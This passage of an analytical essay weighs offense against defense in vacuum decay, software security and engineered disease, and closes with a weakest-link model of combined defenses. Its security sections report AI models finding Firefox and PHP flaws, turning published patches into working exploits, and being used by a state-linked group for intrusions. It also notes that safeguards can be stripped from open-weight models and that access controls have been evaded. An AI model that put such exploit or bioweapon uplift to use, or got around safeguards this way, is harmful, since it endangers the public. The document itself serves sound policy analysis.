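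- Some unknown feature of quantum gravity is 80 percent likely to make the vacuum metastable, and a civilization would then have a 20 percent chance of being able to exploit it. This gives 16 percent.

If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24 percent. The inputs are mostly educated guesses, especially for quantum gravity.

The Higgs route is difficult because it requires precision. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that about 1,000 overlapping Higgs particles could start vacuum decay. This would take less than a kilojoule of energy, but the particles would have to converge as a single, precisely shaped wave. Ordinary collisions almost never produce such a wave, however energetic they are, so Strumia concludes that cosmic rays are safe.

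*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) lists vacuum decay among ten kinds of event that might destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy. Others include self-replicating machines that hunt down life, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone considers the machines certainly possible and 75 percent likely to end a galactic civilization if someone released them. For strange matter, he gives a 20 percent chance that it could happen and an 80 percent chance that it would then be fatal.

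Stone's main worry is the number of actors. He expects space to favor defenders, but explains in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) that defenses may be useless against vacuum decay. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of triggering decay, the chance that at least one did would be about 10 percent in the first century and 63 percent over ten centuries.

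That calculation treats the systems as independent. If they all held similar values, or similar AI systems governed them, the risk would not add up in the same way. Stone considers such convergence one of the best reasons for optimism. Forethought proposes enforcement inside every settled system, because punishment would come too late.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that agents in our universe can cause vacuum decay, yet still expects space combat to be defense-dominant. When another reader objected that this was contradictory, the commenter replied that "defense-dominant" meant that whoever reaches resources first can easily protect them from others. Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so it belongs in a separate category. This definition is consistent, and it suits an argument about who gains resources by attacking. But it means that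 a galaxy could be defense-dominant even if one reckless inhabitant could destroy it.

The commenter allowed for an unusual exception. A civilization in a hurry might start a bubble inside its own territory, so that the surrounding region would be usable only for a short time. Patient rivals would then have less reason to fight for it. A civilization could also threaten decay to extort others, though it would have to convince them that it was willing to die.

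Vacuum decay could also leave the fastest expanders as the only survivors, even though it benefits nobody who causes it. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread outward from one galaxy and trigger decay in some of the galaxies they settle. If the settlers travel at nearly the speed of light, the bubbles of decay behind them can't catch those at the frontier. If they travel more slowly, almost nothing they have settled survives.

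## Can software become cheap to defend?

A developer can rewrite a program so that a particular attack never works again, then send the same repair to every copy, whereas nobody can rebuild a city so that bombs have no effect on it. Software is therefore one of the likelier places for defense to become very cheap, although security specialists have usually thought that attackers have the advantage there.

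### The usual case for attackers, and the case against it

Defenders have to find every serious flaw in a program, while an attacker may need only one. A patch protects a system only once it is installed, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The security firm Mandiant calculated that attackers took an average of five days after a patch was released to exploit the flaws they used in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Organizations, however, needed about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches.

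Flaws can also stay hidden in old code for years. In October 2026 GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and build their code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

But a single flaw is often not enough for an attack. Modern browsers run each web page inside a restricted compartment, so an attacker who breaks the code that displays the page still has to break out of the compartment, and may then have to get past the operating system. If an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three layers, they will get through all three less than 3 percent of the time. Defenders also own the code, so they can search it for flaws using the design documents, or delete a feature that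 keeps causing problems. They can also catch an intruder who hasn't yet done any harm.

### Searching a finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that either the attacker or the defender can have the advantage, depending on how thoroughly both search for flaws. In their model, a program contains N flaws. Each side finds one flaw per unit of effort, up to N, and its finds are random and independent of the other side's. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker gains only from those the defender has missed. Specialists call these zero-days, because the developers have had zero days to repair them.

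If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero-days:

A × (N − D)/N

The table shows this calculation for a program with 10 flaws. In the first three columns, both sides search equally hard. The last column shows how much effort the attacker needs, relative to the defender's, to find one zero-day on average.

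| Flaws the defender finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days for an attacker with equal effort | Effort needed to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 times the defender's |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.6 times |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.4 times |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 times |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | No effort is enough |

When attackers and defenders each search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker with fewer, because the defender's new finds remove more exploitable flaws than the attacker's new finds add. If both search exhaustively, none are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Tools that make searching easier have the same effect as more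 effort on both sides, so they may help attackers first and defenders later.

Even after the defender has found half the flaws, an attacker who puts in equal effort can still expect to find at least one zero-day until the defender misses only about one flaw, however many there were at the start. That means finding nearly 90 percent of the flaws if there are 10, and 99.9 percent if there are 1,000. Layered protection makes this more manageable, because a missed flaw in one layer does little damage if the next layer holds.

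The model also leaves out the flaws that developers add whenever they write new code. If a program gains 20 flaws a month and defenders find 10 percent of its flaws each month, the total levels off at 200. If they find 80 percent, it levels off at 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defense would clearly have the advantage if tools let defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than developers add new ones.

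Much also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders rediscover only about 6 percent of a secret stock of zero-days in a year, which suggests that a defender's search rarely removes the flaws an attacker holds. Automated tools could change this. If both sides run similar systems, they should find more of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favors the defender.

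They get the same pattern for a ground invasion. In their example, a border has 10 points, an attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through, and at most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each point. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come. If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, and a total of 1.2 units get through. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at every point and no attacking troops get through.

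### What AI found in Firefox

In 2026, AI let defenders search software for flaws far more thoroughly. In February, the AI developer Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* then reported that a single release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

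CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to better ways of steering them and filtering out useless reports.

Firefox still had unknown flaws after these searches. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. The drop from 271 to 81 is weak evidence that flaws are running out, because the searches used different models and Mozilla had changed the code in between.

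Two separate searches of the same version would give a better estimate, because their overlap indicates how many flaws remain. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions, if each search finds 100 flaws and 50 appear in both, the program contained about 200. If only 5 appear in both, it contained about 2,000. But similar models would probably find many of the same flaws, which would make the total look smaller than it is.

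### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A browser that updates itself is an easy case, but PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of the world's websites, was much harder. AI agents helped OpenAI find two flaws in PHP that could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password. *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (McHugh and Burrows, 2026) reports that OpenAI led a coalition of researchers and security companies that worked on the problem for two months.

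The patches came out on October 21. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how the FBI advised anyone who couldn't install them immediately to take their websites offline, and how governments and companies around the world did so.

The coalition's head start wasn't complete. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the patches. According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), the security company's network detected attempts from 1,187 internet addresses by the end of the first five days. But the number of new addresses stayed at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday, and no public attack code worked reliably on an ordinary installation.

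*Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in by October 23. The security analyst Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky, because the flaws were unusually hard to exploit and the two security firms that apparently had working attacks kept them private. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported that attackers had succeeded, but not on a large scale.

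On balance this was a success for defenders. Some of the flaws were more than ten years old, and OpenAI thinks AI found them before any attacker did. But defenders may not be able to repeat an emergency effort on this scale every few weeks, and the next flaw could be easier to exploit.

### Is a lead of six or seven months long enough?

Defenders had the strongest models first because developers restricted access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak let selected organizations search their own software for vulnerabilities before models with similar abilities became widely available. That lead shrinks when someone releases a comparable open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards.

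*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the frontier's lead over open-weight models at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists an estimate of six to seven months, dated October 16, 2026.

The best open model in Epoch AI's comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's parameters for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first.

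Whether six or seven months is enough depends mainly on how quickly operators install patches. In a simple example, defenders need two months to find a flaw and prepare the patch, and operators then patch half of the remaining machines every 55 days, roughly the pace in Verizon's report. About 18 percent of machines would still be exposed when an open model catches up after six and a half months. Another month of lead would lower that to 12 percent, while patching twice as fast would lower it to 3 percent.

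However, the lead helps much less once a repair becomes public, because a weaker model can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each of six recent Firefox versions came out, including repairs Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model broke all six versions. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

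The experiment also shows why working attacks are hard to build. The published flaws weren't enough by themselves, and attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. The project cost over $100,000, including preparation. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed, though Ament and colleagues warn that an attempt with better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

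Keeping the code secret may not help much either. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model produced 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which is fast by past standards, but the attacks in the Firefox experiment were faster. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep repairs private until they are ready to ship.

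### How much have attackers gained so far?

Attackers have used AI in real operations as well as in tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work.

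Open models have similar limits. AISI tested one, GLM-5.2, on a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model tended to stall after about 11 steps, even though no defenders were watching the network. But an attempt cost only about $46, so an attacker could afford to try many times.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April 2026. He thought there would have been more break-ins but no collapse, and that little had changed in the weeks after GLM-5.3 became available. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but says October made him nervous. He points out that an attacker who can break Firefox still has to get people to visit the right web page.

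His evidence is weaker than it seems. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when it came out in August, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. So the lack of a disaster after its release doesn't show what a Mythos-level open model would do. Criminals may also need months to build a business around a new model.

### Who stays exposed

Automatic updates do little for software that nobody maintains. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. Sanabria points out that 12-year-old home routers, network storage devices and many company appliances also contain PHP. He considers them low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over a network, but an intruder already inside the network may use one to reach better-protected machines.

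Hospitals can't easily shut equipment down to update it, and may depend on machines that only run with old software. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft released a patch. Attackers can also get help from open models such as GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking tasks that testers gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

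Small organizations used to have some protection because skilled attackers had better uses for their time, but automation weakens that protection. An attack that costs $10 per attempt and works once in a thousand attempts breaks even if a success brings in $10,000, so a dentist's office may be worth attacking. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn warns that anyone with modest savings can run a smaller version of the language model GLM-5.3 continuously, with almost no human involvement. For many small organizations, the best defense is probably to rent software from a company that patches it for them.

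Many intruders get in without exploiting a software flaw, by tricking an employee into giving up a password or buying one that somebody else stole. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave these attacks for later work, and the number of ways to fool people isn't obviously finite.

### Software with a proof

Developers can also rule out whole types of flaw in advance instead of searching for flaws one at a time. Many serious flaws come from programs that read or write memory they shouldn't, and some programming languages prevent nearly all such errors. Google reported that after it began writing much of its new Android code in these languages, memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, even though most of the old code remained.

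In formal verification, developers write a precise description of what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always matches it. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The US military later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and invited specialists to attack it. Even with access to one of the less important programs on board, they couldn't reach the flight controls.

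Cost has been the main obstacle to verifying software. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years verifying roughly 8,700 lines of code, and a browser has tens of millions. AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs, which should make verification much cheaper. But a proof covers only what the description includes, and it holds only if the hardware works as expected. In 2018 researchers showed that flaws in common processors could leak secrets from programs with no errors in their own code.

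Verified software costs almost nothing to keep protected. Developers pay for the proof once, and every copy has the same protection, so owners don't have to decide each year whether the threat still justifies the expense. However, developers have to repeat some of the work whenever they change the code.

In the long run, defenders will probably have a large advantage in maintained software. They can search for flaws before release, their repairs can reach every copy, and proofs can rule out some kinds of flaws permanently. The transition could easily take a decade, because old devices stay in use that long, and it is likely to be expensive and sometimes dangerous, especially for hospitals and public services. The events of 2026 make a general collapse look unlikely, but they did not include a widely available attack on a flaw that was both easy to exploit and present nearly everywhere.

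Attackers may not become much rarer, however, because they lose so little when they fail. A criminal whose program fails against a well-protected bank has lost a few dollars and can try someone else, whereas a general who attacks a strong fortress can lose an army. Reducing attackers' income may work better. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments to hackers fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay and partly because police had disrupted two of the largest gangs. The remaining income is still enough to attract new attackers.

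## Can people be cheaply defended against engineered disease?

An infectious disease spreads without further effort from whoever released it, because each infected person makes more of the pathogen and passes it on. Defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, whereas a software company can send a fix to every copy of a program within days. For this reason, many specialists consider biology offense-dominant, meaning that attack is easier than defense.

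COVID-19 gives a rough measure of how far defenses lag behind a new disease. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine less than 11 months later, a record for a new disease. By the end of 2021, the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the World Health Organization's estimate, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The International Monetary Fund put the lost economic output at $13.8 trillion through 2024. The American program that financed several of the vaccines cost somewhat more than $10 billion, about a thousandth of that loss, so lack of time limited the defense much more than lack of money.

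Even an attack with a disease that doesn't spread from person to person can cost far more to clean up than to carry out. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a single government scientist had mailed them. Cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million.

Defenders have defeated a disease completely when they had time. An international campaign that began in 1967 eradicated smallpox within about a decade for roughly $300 million. But the vaccine was already more than 150 years old, and the virus never changed enough for the vaccine to stop working.

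A new disease might spread around the world before a vaccine is ready. If cases double every three days and nothing slows them, one infection becomes four billion in about 96 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, hopes to have vaccines ready for first use 100 days after scientists identify a threat. Real epidemics slow down as people stay home or become immune, but a vaccine also takes months to reach everyone, so people need other protection in the meantime.

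### Respirators

The cheapest stopgap is probably a good mask. A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means that the wearer breathes in 1 percent of what is in the air. *The four pillars*, a biodefense plan based largely on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, compares the main types:

| Type | Protection factor | Price each |
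|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Reusable rubber half-mask with filters | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
| Battery-powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

Disposable masks may not protect workers well enough in an extreme pandemic. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis that found N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a disease as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu. Reusable half-masks protect better and cost less in the long run. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a half-mask costs $20 to $40 and lasts thousands of shifts. If it replaces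 a new $1 mask every shift, it pays for itself within 40 shifts.

Protection multiplies when everyone wears a respirator that filters air in both directions. If the infected person's respirator stops 99 percent of outgoing particles and the other person's stops 99 percent of incoming ones, only one particle in 10,000 gets through.

In RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025), Patel, Milton and colleagues calculated how much protection a near-worst-case airborne disease would require. They assumed that a single inhaled particle could infect someone and that the pathogen never died in the air on its own. They concluded that, for workers in the riskiest jobs, multiplying the protection factors of the two masks by the number of times clean air replaces the room's air each hour should give at least 100,000. Two masks with a factor of 200 each give 40,000, so 2.5 air changes an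 hour would bring the total to 100,000.

Protective equipment would be cheap. RAND counts 16 million Americans whose work keeps power, water, food and other vital services running. Respirators for all of them at $50 each would cost $800 million, and 10 million portable air filters at $100 each would cost $1 billion. The total is about $5 per American, though storing the equipment and replacing aging parts would add to that. The US government bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024.

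However, these estimates assume that people behave almost perfectly. Workers would have to keep their masks on indoors throughout an outbreak, and everyone else would mostly have to stay home. *The four pillars* aims to get respirators to critical workers within 24 hours. One reader doubted that the US emergency agency could deliver so many respirators so quickly when every region would need help at once.

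### Cleaning indoor air

Filters and lamps installed in buildings avoid some of these difficulties because they work before anyone knows there is an outbreak. One air change an hour removes about 63 percent of a room's airborne particles in that hour, and three remove about 95 percent.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin imagined a plague in which each case infects 18 others and guessed that filtered air could cut that number to nine or fewer. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* gives a more optimistic estimate, that cleaning indoor air on a mass scale would cut the spread of a measles-like disease by 68 percent. Each case would still infect almost six people, so the outbreak would keep growing until something else stopped it. But if each case normally infected three people, the same cut would bring that number to just under one, and the outbreak would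 die out.

Ultraviolet light can also disable microbes in the air. Upper-room lamps shine above people's heads, where the light can't harm their eyes or skin. In a South African hospital, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs and found that upper-room lamps prevented about 80 percent of infections. Lamps in some Philadelphia-area classrooms seemed to prevent most measles cases during a 1941 epidemic, but later school trials found little benefit, probably because children also caught the disease on buses and at home.

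Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living skin, so they can shine directly on an occupied room. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, they cut airborne bacteria by 98 percent, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* considers them potentially the most effective indoor measure but cautions that they are too expensive for mass use and lack long-term data on human safety.

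### Finding an outbreak and screening DNA orders

Masks don't help if nobody knows they need to wear them. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed it, because people usually stay fairly well for years after infection. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone detected it.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common, unlike ordinary tests, which look for a particular pathogen. Patel and colleagues recommend sequencing waste from aircraft at ten major international airports every day, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. They want the system to detect a disease before it has infected 1 percent of the population. In their fastest scenario, where cases double every 1.6 days, detection at 1 percent would leave about nine days before half the population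 was infected.

*The four pillars* estimates that a first version of such a system would cost less than about $100 million a year. But sequencing can show that something is spreading without showing how harmful it is. Governments might have to tell people to stay home because of a disease that had not yet made anyone visibly ill, and many people would probably refuse.

Screening DNA orders makes an attack harder to prepare. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Free software keeps the cost low. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that proteins redesigned with AI could get past screening software. After its makers fixed the problem, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to be harmful. But screening protects everyone only if every supplier does it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic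 report*, lists DNA screening among the gaps in American safeguards.

### Why general barriers matter more than any one vaccine

Testing and manufacturing a vaccine now take longer than designing it. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year. Factories that can switch quickly between vaccines would help, as would nasal vaccines that people can give themselves. Buterin hopes vaccines can be made locally within days of a disease's detection, though that would leave almost no time for safety tests.

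A deliberate attacker can get around even very good vaccines. Suppose scientists list 100 possible threats and prepare vaccines for 95. If a natural outbreak comes from a random threat on the list, a vaccine will be ready 95 percent of the time. But an attacker who knows which vaccines exist can choose one of the other five threats, or something that isn't on the list. *The four pillars* therefore calls the list approach ultimately doomed against a determined adversary. According to *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, each product developed under the "one bug, one drug" approach also often takes years and costs billions of dollars over its lifetime.

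A filter catches particles whatever they contain. To get around it, an attacker would need a disease that spreads by another route, and modern sanitation already makes water and food much easier to protect than air. An attacker's main advantage over a vaccine maker is being able to invent a new disease, and general barriers reduce that advantage.

Filtering an office's air also protects against colds and flu, which is a reason to keep doing it even if nobody ever attacks. Stockpiles and vaccine programs, like the guards in the farm example, are tempting to drop while the threat is rare. In August 2025, for example, the US health department wound down 22 projects using the mRNA technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* suggests that defenses like air filtering might also deter attackers, who would see little point in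 trying.

### How much does AI help an attacker?

Making a dangerous pathogen has required laboratory skills that few people have, and AI might make those skills less necessary. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other half could use the internet without AI models. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group.

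The AI group did tend to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models often caused the failures, which some people had taken as evidence that hands-on skill was still a strong barrier. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to start with the right materials and only 12 succeeded, a rate of 21 percent. But only 29 of them were following a workable plan, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat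 of the trial could well find a larger effect.

AI already helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Developers' own tests suggest that the danger is greater for known weapons than for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic judged that the model's November successor couldn't replace them either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but doubts that the company's tests would show in advance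 that a model was about to gain that ability. The public versions of these models block risky biology requests, but users can remove such blocks from open-weight models.

In September Anthropic also reported five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote the company's view that the cases did not show an imminent threat. The company was more concerned that researchers tied to "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls. These were skilled scientists with laboratories, so a test of novices reveals little about them.

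AI speeds up defense as well. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says its models are accelerating the development of new treatments. But safeguards against misuse can hinder that work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent because so many had been harmless, but still barred areas such as virology. Vaccine researchers need virology too, so they have to apply for special access. Trials, manufacturing and delivery take most of the time needed to get a treatment to people, so faster design may help defenders less than attackers, who don't need to prove that anything is safe.

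### Mirror life

In one case, scientists decided that the best defense was not to build the technology. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked toward mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might largely escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They would also have few natural predators. The scientists thought that nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to support the work, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

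Mirror bacteria would overwhelm the defenses that work best against other diseases. If they lived in soil and dust, masks on infected people would do little to keep the air clean, so the combined protection factor would fall from 10,000 to 100. People would need sealed homes with filtered air, and full protective suits to go outside. RAND's researchers think this defense is plausible, but they mainly recommend building prototypes to find out whether it works. Finland and Switzerland have enough shelters for their own populations, but those are only about 0.2 percent of humanity, and the shelters would protect them only until the food ran out. Crops and livestock would also be at risk.

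Safety then depends on everyone able to build such bacteria agreeing not to, the kind of agreement that a strong defense was supposed to make unnecessary. This one should be easier to keep than most, because few laboratories could attempt the work and a weapon that would also infect its owner's crops has no obvious use. There is still disagreement about which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, has argued that mirror organisms are too distant a prospect to justify halting research on the molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs.

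### Will biology stay offense-dominant?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that attackers have the advantage in biology because disease spreads by itself, while the response has to reach huge numbers of people quickly. He thought technology might eventually change this but expected prevention to be the main defense until then. Bostrom warns that attackers may always have the advantage.

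*The four pillars* agrees that a race to treat each new disease favors the attacker. To avoid that race, it proposes putting protection in place before an attack. It estimates that the United States could stockpile respirators, develop ways to seal buildings in an emergency and set up early detection for less than $1 billion by the end of 2027.

The disagreement is therefore more about whether governments will prepare than about physics. Buterin complains that many useful measures would need at most $5 billion of public money and still aren't happening, even after COVID-19. For a disease that spreads between people, the case for barriers seems strong because the equipment exists, costs little and doesn't require defenders to guess which disease an attacker will choose. But few countries have much of it, so biology remains offense-dominant in practice, and there is not yet a tested design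 for defending against something like mirror bacteria.

### Who would use disease as a weapon?

A contagious disease is a bad way to take land, because it crosses borders and may kill the people who released it. It is better suited to someone who wants destruction for its own sake.

Disease becomes useful to a conqueror who can protect their own side. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor. Hernán Cortés took the city the next year. Many of his Spanish soldiers were immune because they had survived the disease as children. The Spanish hadn't planned the epidemic, but it helped them conquer an empire that far outnumbered them.

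A modern government that wanted the same advantage would have to vaccinate its population in secret and hope that the pathogen didn't change. Good general barriers would make the advantage easier to get, because a country could install them openly as ordinary public health measures. If only one country had them, it would have less to fear from a disease that devastated its rivals. An AI system that sought power would not need barriers, because it would have no body to infect.

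If protection is widespread, disease loses most of its value to a conqueror, and a single attacker is less likely to be able to ruin careful and careless societies alike. One researcher, commenting on *The four pillars*, reports that places which kept COVID-19 out, many of them islands, had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021. Barriers could give other countries some of that advantage, but not all of them can afford barriers yet. A scientist in Nigeria, responding to the same plan, said that many regions have no central sewers to sample and that sequencing supplies cost too much even for a laboratory that already owns a sequencer.

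## Is one undefended domain enough to undo the rest?

A society could have secure borders and well-maintained software but still be almost helpless against an engineered disease. How much that gap matters depends on how the society's defenses combine.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can produce something a whole community shares:

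- Under the summation rule, only the total counts. Allies who pool their troops in one army come close to this.
- Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. If each family on a low island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the flood comes in over the lowest stretch.
- Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Once one laboratory has a working vaccine, it hardly matters that the others failed.

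In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian points out that a city's safety might depend on the total work put into one wall (total effort), the height of that wall at its lowest point (weakest link), or, if the city has several walls, the height of the highest one (best shot). Many real systems combine these rules. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot task, but eradicating a disease is a weakest-link one. Smallpox threatened every country until vaccinators stopped it in the last one, Somalia, in 1977.

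Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because nobody can rely on a neighbor's extra effort. But Varian showed that under the weakest-link rule, protection can't rise above the level that suits whoever gains least from it relative to their costs. If costs vary, adding members tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable and a summation system more reliable. A large alliance of gentle societies with one common perimeter would therefore depend on its least motivated member.

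### A chain of four defenses

Suppose a society can be attacked in four domains and survives a given period only if its defenses hold in all of them. Its defenses are strong in three domains and weak in the fourth, and they fail independently.

| Chance that each strong domain holds | Chance that the weak domain holds | Chance of surviving one period | Chance of surviving ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
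| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.0007 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Making the three strong domains ten times less likely to fail adds about one percentage point to the chance of surviving one period, while raising the weak domain's chance of holding to 0.9 adds 39 points. Even if all four domains are strong, there is a one-in-three chance of failure over ten periods, so long-term survival requires every domain to be extremely reliable.

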